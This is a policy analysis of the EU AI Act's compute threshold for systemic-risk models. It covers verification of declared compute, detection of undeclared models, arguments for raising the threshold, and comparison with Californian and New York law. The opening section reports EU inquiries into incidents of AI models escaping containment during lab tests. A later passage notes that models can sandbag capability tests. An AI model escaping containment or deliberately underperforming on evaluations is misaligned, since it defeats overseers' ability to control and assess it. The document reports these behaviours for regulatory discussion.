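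*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen described a further round of questions to reporters in Lisbon. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office sent both companies specific questions about the incidents on 6 November. Bloomberg dates the Commission's questions about the break-ins to October. The Commission asked about every case of a model escaping containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security.

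Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so a legal deadline for reporting is little help in such cases.

In early December, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported the same position on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

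A case against either company would depend partly on whether the Act applies to tests inside a laboratory. The Act exempts research, and lawyers quoted in October argued that the Commission therefore has no authority over testing. But Bloomberg's sources say the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Commission's position looks reasonable for a model that the developer sells in the EU, because Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development and the Commission's guidelines treat the model's lifecycle as starting with pre-training. The position is weaker for an experimental model that never reaches the market. No court has decided the question.

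The decision is also politically sensitive. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law. Researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The six months end in early February 2027, so proceedings opened in December or January would fall within them.

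### Checking declared compute

The Commission also has to know which models are above the threshold. A developer might underreport a model's training compute or not report the model at all, which Erben and colleagues treat as two separate problems.

A declared figure is easier to check, because the AI Office can calculate the compute from the model's design and again from the hardware, then compare the results. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Its records show that 6,000 H100s ran for 60 days at 40% utilisation:

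- from the design: 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP
- from the hardware: 6,000 × 60 × 86,400 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 = 1.23 × 10^25 FLOP

The second figure is 37% higher and above the threshold. That would justify further questions but wouldn't prove that the developer had broken the rules. Repeated forward passes, which don't count, could by themselves raise the hardware figure to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The gap could also come from private synthetic data, which does count.

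Erben and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report both estimates. They also want notifications to include the training time, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation and the model's basic design. The Commission's guidelines let developers choose their own method, so the AI Office may have to request the data for a second estimate. Access to the model's parameters would only partly help, because the parameter count doesn't show how many tokens the model processed.

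### Finding undeclared models

The AI Office could start looking for undeclared models by checking public test scores. A model would deserve a closer look if it performed unusually well for its reported compute or matched models known to be above the threshold. But compute estimates based on test scores are imprecise, especially for reasoning models. An efficient model such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash would also attract suspicion, even though it is probably below the threshold.

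Cloud companies' usage records provide better evidence. Erben and colleagues suggest that the law could require these companies to identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing, much as banks must under money-laundering rules. The AI Office may lack the authority to demand the usage records, since Article 91 allows requests to a model's provider and doesn't mention the company that rents out the chips. Cloud companies may also refuse to share information that could expose their customers' secrets.

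Some developers train on their own chips, so they would not appear in cloud records. To cover these developers, Erben and colleagues propose a database of large computing clusters and their owners. It would show which companies could train a model above 10^25 FLOP, but not whether they had done so.

Employees can provide the missing detail. Erben and colleagues recommended protected channels for whistleblowers at both developers and cloud companies, and the AI Office now runs a whistleblower channel. According to Help Net Security, people with a professional connection to a developer can use its secure inbox to report a violation and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Companies that build products on a model can complain through a separate channel, though they are more likely to notice missing documentation than undeclared training.

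Erben and colleagues conclude that comprehensive checking is probably not feasible without new legal powers or international agreements, because much of the hardware and most of the developers are outside the EU. Checking is easier for a well-known model on public sale, because the AI Office knows it exists and can demand the records. It is hardest for a model that a company trains on its own chips and uses only internally. Such a model has no public test scores or cloud provider records, so the Commission may not find out about it unless an employee comes forward.

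## Does 10^25 FLOP still pick out the right models?

10^25 FLOP is now too low to single out the most advanced AI models. Dozens of models have passed it, and the largest known training run used about 50 times as much. It is also too high to identify every model with the abilities that worried lawmakers in 2023, because developers can now reach those abilities with far less compute. Critics have raised both objections, and the European Commission has so far not changed the threshold.

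### The case for raising it to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. In their view, the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and gives the AI Office more work than it can do well. They would use compute to pick out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range for planning staffing.

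The table shows how different thresholds would have applied to Epoch AI's list of 33 models from mid-2025. It covers the 25 that have a compute estimate.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models at or above it | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | 12 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 | 8 |
| 3.1 × 10^25 | 11 | 6 |
| 5.1 × 10^25 | 4 | 4 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 2 |

The two models above 10^26 FLOP were Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-4.5 and some of the eight models without an estimate may also have exceeded that level. Even so, a 10^26 threshold would probably have covered fewer than 10 models in mid-2025, and a threshold of 2 or 3 × 10^25 would have suited the study's aim better. A 10^26 threshold may suit that aim by the end of 2026, when the median forecasts put 24 to 30 models above it, although so far there is public evidence of only three to six.

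A stronger argument for raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP is that the threshold would again be about a fifth of the largest known training run. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the largest model on Epoch's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest known run is now Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues also want the threshold changed regularly, with a review twice a year of how many models it captures, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient algorithms have become. The compute behind leading models has grown four- to five-fold a year, so it roughly doubles every six months. At each review, the regulator would have to allow for models trained with about twice as much compute as current ones. Because training runs take two to six months, a developer could start one under one threshold and finish it under another.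 To give developers warning, the regulator would publish a non-binding range for future thresholds.

### What a higher threshold would let through

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would exclude every Chinese, European and Saudi model on the mid-2025 list, according to Epoch's figures. The largest of these, Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Plus, used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Among the 2026 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 would also fall below it, since both probably used between 1 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. These two are among the most capable models that anyone can download, and users can train away the safeguards of such models. Their developers would no longer have to notify the Commission unless it designated the models individually.

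The concern about overloading the AI Office is also weaker than it first appears, because the Act leaves the testing to developers. A longer list of models above the threshold mainly gives the Office more notifications and reports to read, whereas Erben and colleagues write as if the Office had to carry out a demanding assessment of each model.

Developers bear most of the burden. The Code's exception for models that are similarly safe to an existing one reduces it somewhat, but mainly for established companies. Raising the threshold would significantly reduce the burden on a small company whose model is just above 10^25 FLOP.

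### Capable models below the threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023.

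Three years, or 36 months, have passed since the political deal on the Act. If the same rate continued, the compute needed to match a 10^25 FLOP model of December 2023 would have fallen as follows:

- number of halvings: 36 ÷ 8 = 4.5
- total reduction: 2^4.5 = 23-fold
- compute needed in December 2026: 10^25 ÷ 23 = 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The 5- and 14-month limits give 7 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Even at the slowest rate in that interval, training the equivalent of a 2023 frontier model would take well under the current threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

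These figures are rough because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and their data ends before reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques can replace about nine tenths of pre-training, which suggests that progress on some tasks has since been faster. Evidence about the largest models is scarce because measuring an improvement properly requires training a model both with and without it, which Erben and colleagues describe as prohibitively expensive at the frontier. They ask whether the AI Office could fund a few such experiments.

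DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in 2026, reasons about as well as Gemini 3 Pro in DeepSeek's own tests, although its pre-training took only a quarter of the threshold compute. If the forum estimate for Gemini 3 Pro is roughly right, Google used around 100 times as much compute as DeepSeek did. V4-Flash is weaker in other areas, but a model can be dangerous in one field without matching larger models in every other. Distillation can produce more models like this below the threshold, because the legal compute count leaves out the parent model's training.

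The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Erben and colleagues rely on this power when they argue that lowering the threshold should be a last resort. A lower threshold would capture many old and unremarkable models along with the few efficient ones that matter. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Adding a release date to the test could exclude older models, but it would make the rule more complicated.

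Designation helps only if the Commission uses it, and the Commission doesn't appear to have announced any designations. In *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in February that an internal Commission document had lowered the priority of the criteria for designating models. Annex XIII of the Act already lists criteria, so the Commission can act without new ones. Still, a developer of an efficient model has little guidance on when to expect a designation.

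### Is training compute losing its link to capability?

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and capability is becoming less predictable and that small models often outperform larger ones. She also pointed out that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific basis. Better data and training techniques can improve a model without much extra compute, she added, and a fixed threshold quickly goes out of date.

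Erben and colleagues argue, in reply to Hooker, that designation can deal with capable small models and that regulators can adjust the threshold as techniques improve. They agree that regulators should explain their figures, and offer the aim of capturing the leading models as a justification. These answers would work under an active regulator, but the Commission has neither moved the threshold nor publicly designated a model. Hooker's prediction about fixed numbers therefore fits the EU's situation in 2026 better than their reply does.

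Inference is the computation a model performs to produce an answer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes between using more inference during training and using more after release, when customers put questions to the model. He argues that rapid growth in inference after release could derail regulation based on training compute, because a model could gain ability without more training.

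The 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to training compute, so it doesn't account for how much compute a model uses to answer a question. A model with 50 billion active parameters performs about 2 × (5 × 10^10) = 10^11 operations to generate a token. A direct answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 10^14 FLOP, and an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10^16. The second answer may be far better, but the model's training compute is the same, so its legal status doesn't change.

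Ord thinks inference during training has less predictable effects. A developer can have a model reason at great length, keep its best answers, train a new model to produce them directly, and then repeat the process with the improved model. The EU's count covers some of this work, because it includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data and, very probably, the compute used to generate answers for reinforcement learning. The growth of reinforcement learning is therefore a smaller problem for the Act than the growth of inference after release.

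Erben and colleagues consider inference after release outside the scope of a threshold for developers, because they expect the companies that use a model to adopt inference techniques. That expectation was reasonable for some early methods, such as generating many answers and picking the best. It fits current products less well, because developers now train their models to reason at length and sell that ability themselves.

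Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk and argue that regulators should use it only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would receive closer attention, and testing it would then help determine which safeguards it needs. They think no other measure is both available as early and as easy for outsiders to verify. Heim also co-wrote the JRC study, so the two works are not independent support.

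Heim and Koessler's defence of compute as an initial filter answers much of Hooker's criticism, since a filter can tolerate some errors. But the Act uses compute as more than an initial filter, because all the extra duties apply once a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Code lets developers match their safeguards to the risks they find, which brings the system closer to what Heim and Koessler propose. However, a developer still has to do most of the testing to show that its model is low-risk.

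Evidence from 2026 suggests that compute and capability are still linked, but less closely. Before post-training, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash matches the much larger V4-Pro. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better data selection, one of the factors Hooker emphasised. But the models that lead Epoch AI's capability index in late 2026 come from two of the companies with the most computing power.

Erben and colleagues write that compute thresholds would become useless for finding advanced models in advance if developers stopped training larger base models and kept improving existing ones with post-training that uses little compute. Capabilities would then rise while total compute hardly changed, so lowering the threshold would not separate the advanced models from the rest. They saw no sign of this in 2025. Since then, no training run larger than Grok 4's has become public, which fits such a change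 but could also reflect growing secrecy.

### Why the objections point in opposite directions

A threshold can follow the leading models or a fixed level of ability. In 2023 the two aims led to much the same number, because the models with the most worrying abilities were also the largest. They have since separated:

| Aim | Equivalent in December 2026 of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 |
|---|---|
| Capture every model as capable as a 10^25 FLOP model of 2023 | About 4 × 10^23 FLOP |
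| Stay at a fifth of the largest known training run | About 10^26 FLOP |
| Keep up with growth of four- to five-fold a year | 6 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |

The first two figures differ by a factor of more than 200, so a compromise between them would meet neither aim. The figure in the last row exceeds even Grok 4's training compute, so a threshold tied to the long-term trend might not capture any publicly known model.

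The choice between these aims depends partly on whether an ability stays dangerous as it spreads. Erben and colleagues argue that society can adapt. For example, companies may fix the software flaws a model can find, or use other models to defend themselves, and an ability that was alarming in 2023 may then matter less. This supports a higher threshold. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons, because better defences may take many years to build while the model becomes available to more people.

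The Act's wording favours a threshold that moves with the most advanced models. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those models, so a model can lose that status when others overtake it. Article 51(3), in the European Commission's online text, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art", and lists algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as possible reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to capture a fixed level of ability, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because developers can afford larger training runs. Article 51(3) doesn't specify whether to raise or lower the thresholds, set a deadline, or fix how often they must be reviewed.

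The Commission must change the threshold when necessary, but it has considerable freedom to decide when that is. A member state could in principle take the Commission to court for failing to act. The state would have to show that a change was necessary, and the Commission could answer that rebuttals and designations already correct the threshold's errors.

The same paragraph requires the Commission to supplement the benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities. This could matter more than the compute threshold, because Article 51(1) already makes capability the formal test and allows "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" for measuring it, while exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets that test. But without official benchmarks, compute remains the only test that a developer can apply with any certainty.

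The Commission would change the figure by adopting a delegated act under Article 97. The European Parliament and the Council would normally have three months to object, and either could extend this by another three. A new threshold adopted in December 2026 would probably not take effect before March 2027.

### Two years of pressure for a change

In a government paper of 20 January 2025, before the duties applied, France asked the Commission to set a new threshold, along with new criteria and indicators, by 2 August that year (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). France also called for a pause in legislation. A delegated act would fit both requests, because the Commission could change the number without reopening the law.

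Some in the industry also wanted a higher threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for 10^26 FLOP, ideally before August 2025. It argued that 10^25 would cover less capable models than lawmakers had intended. It also objected to adding the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train the original, because a company just below the threshold might then avoid small safety improvements to stay under it. The Commission's final guidelines partly addressed this concern with the one-third test for companies that modify another developer's model, but they still count all the training that a developer adds to its own model.

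By the summer, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have exempted both models on Epoch's list from the French company Mistral AI. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped write the Code's safety chapter, also favoured revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the classification.

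The Commission planned to brief member states on the update at a European AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider programme to simplify digital rules. That briefing didn't lead to a public proposal. In February 2026, a review of the threshold was still among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). On 9 April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission still hadn't committed to one.

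The July 2026 amendment to the Act left Article 51 unchanged, and enforcement began in August with the threshold from 2023. The Commission can now get technical advice for a review from its scientific panel. According to the Commission's page about the panel, it advises on how to classify general-purpose models. Neither the panel nor the Commission appears to have announced a new threshold by early December.

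The Commission has some reasons to wait before raising the threshold. Developers need stable rules, and the AI Office is still learning from its first notifications how many models exceed the current figure. Raising it could also look like a retreat while the Commission considers proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, even though their largest models would probably remain covered. But more models cross the threshold with each month of delay, and their developers have to start preparing for duties that a later change might remove.

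### A threshold that moves with the frontier

Erben and colleagues consider linking the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute, which on current figures would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold would then rise as larger models appeared, without a new political decision each time, and older models would fall below it.

The method depends on information the leading developers no longer publish. Because Grok 4 has been the largest known run since July 2025, the threshold would not have changed for 17 months, though actual training runs may have grown. The Commission could use confidential notifications instead, but other developers would then have to comply with a threshold they couldn't check. A company could also influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose a large run, perhaps to exempt its smaller models from the extra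 duties.

A formula based on the average growth of frontier models would be harder to manipulate, but it would still follow a trend that may have changed and would ignore improvements in algorithms. These problems help explain why Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent expert body that can adjust the threshold at any time. It could respond quickly to a breakthrough, but developers would have less certainty than under a fixed timetable.

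### Tests of capability

Testing models directly would avoid having to infer their capability from compute, which is uncertain. The submission in the German lobby register proposes giving developers the option of tests that measure abilities such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and working independently with tools. An optional test would mostly help developers, since those with weak models would choose it, while those with strong, efficient models could skip it and rely on their low compute.

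A mandatory test would catch efficient models too, but Erben and colleagues identify several difficulties. Scores change with the wording of the questions, and most benchmarks cover a narrow field. A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because the testers may have failed to draw it out. Developers can also train or instruct a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The regulator could reduce some of these problems by combining many benchmarks into one score and standardising how testers run them.

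A capability test can't replace the early notification, because it can only be run once the model exists. It would work better as a second stage that confirms or removes the classification soon after training. For such a test, the Commission could use the Joint Research Centre's (2025) separate proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities, along with its studies of safety benchmarks and of a model's reach.

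### Users and cost

A weak model used by hundreds of millions of people could do more harm than a powerful one with few customers. Recital 111 of the Act allows thresholds to reflect the number of users and how a developer puts a model on the market. At present, the number of business users matters only for designation.

Reach is a good measure of how widely a failure would spread, for example if a popular assistant gave people false information before an election, but not of the dangers that the Code puts first. A single customer could misuse a model to develop a weapon, and a model that its developer uses only internally has no outside users. The number of users is also unknown until after release, so the Commission would get no early warning from a threshold based on it.

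Training cost is available earlier than FLOP and is easier for the public to understand, but it changes with market prices. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about $7 million, while the same run costs about $20 million at late-2026 rental prices. A law would also have to specify whether salaries, experiments and failed runs count. Over the long run, a fixed sum would buy more compute as chips improve, so the regulator would have to correct for that trend too.

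### Rules based on the developer

California and New York set thresholds for both training compute and developer revenue. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

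| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
| What counts | Nearly all computation that improves the model, including private synthetic data | The original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
| Size of the developer | No minimum | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates, for the main duties |
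| Capable models below the figure | The Commission can designate them | No power to designate them |
| Changing the figure | The Commission, by delegated act | The legislature, with yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology |

California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's. The developer of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has the full set of extra duties in the EU, but the model isn't a frontier model in California. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would bring the two systems closer, although developers would still have to count compute differently for each. California also includes integer operations, so a developer couldn't lower the count by training in an integer number format.

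The revenue test separates large companies from small ones more directly than compute does. It would have protected young European companies without exempting the medium-sized models of Google or OpenAI. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded laboratory with no products could train one of the world's most capable models while earning less than $500 million. SB 53 partly covers this case by requiring smaller developers of frontier models to publish basic information about those models and report critical safety incidents.

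In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a first version of the RAISE Act that set its threshold by developers' spending instead of their revenue. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. A similar clause in EU law would cover some of the efficient models that the Commission now has to find and designate one by one.

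The Commission can change the compute threshold and add capability benchmarks under Article 51(3). A revenue test would probably require a new law, because it would change which companies have the duties and not just the threshold for a model. France and Germany could therefore get a higher threshold fairly quickly if the Commission agreed, but an exemption for smaller developers would have to go back through the Parliament and the Council.
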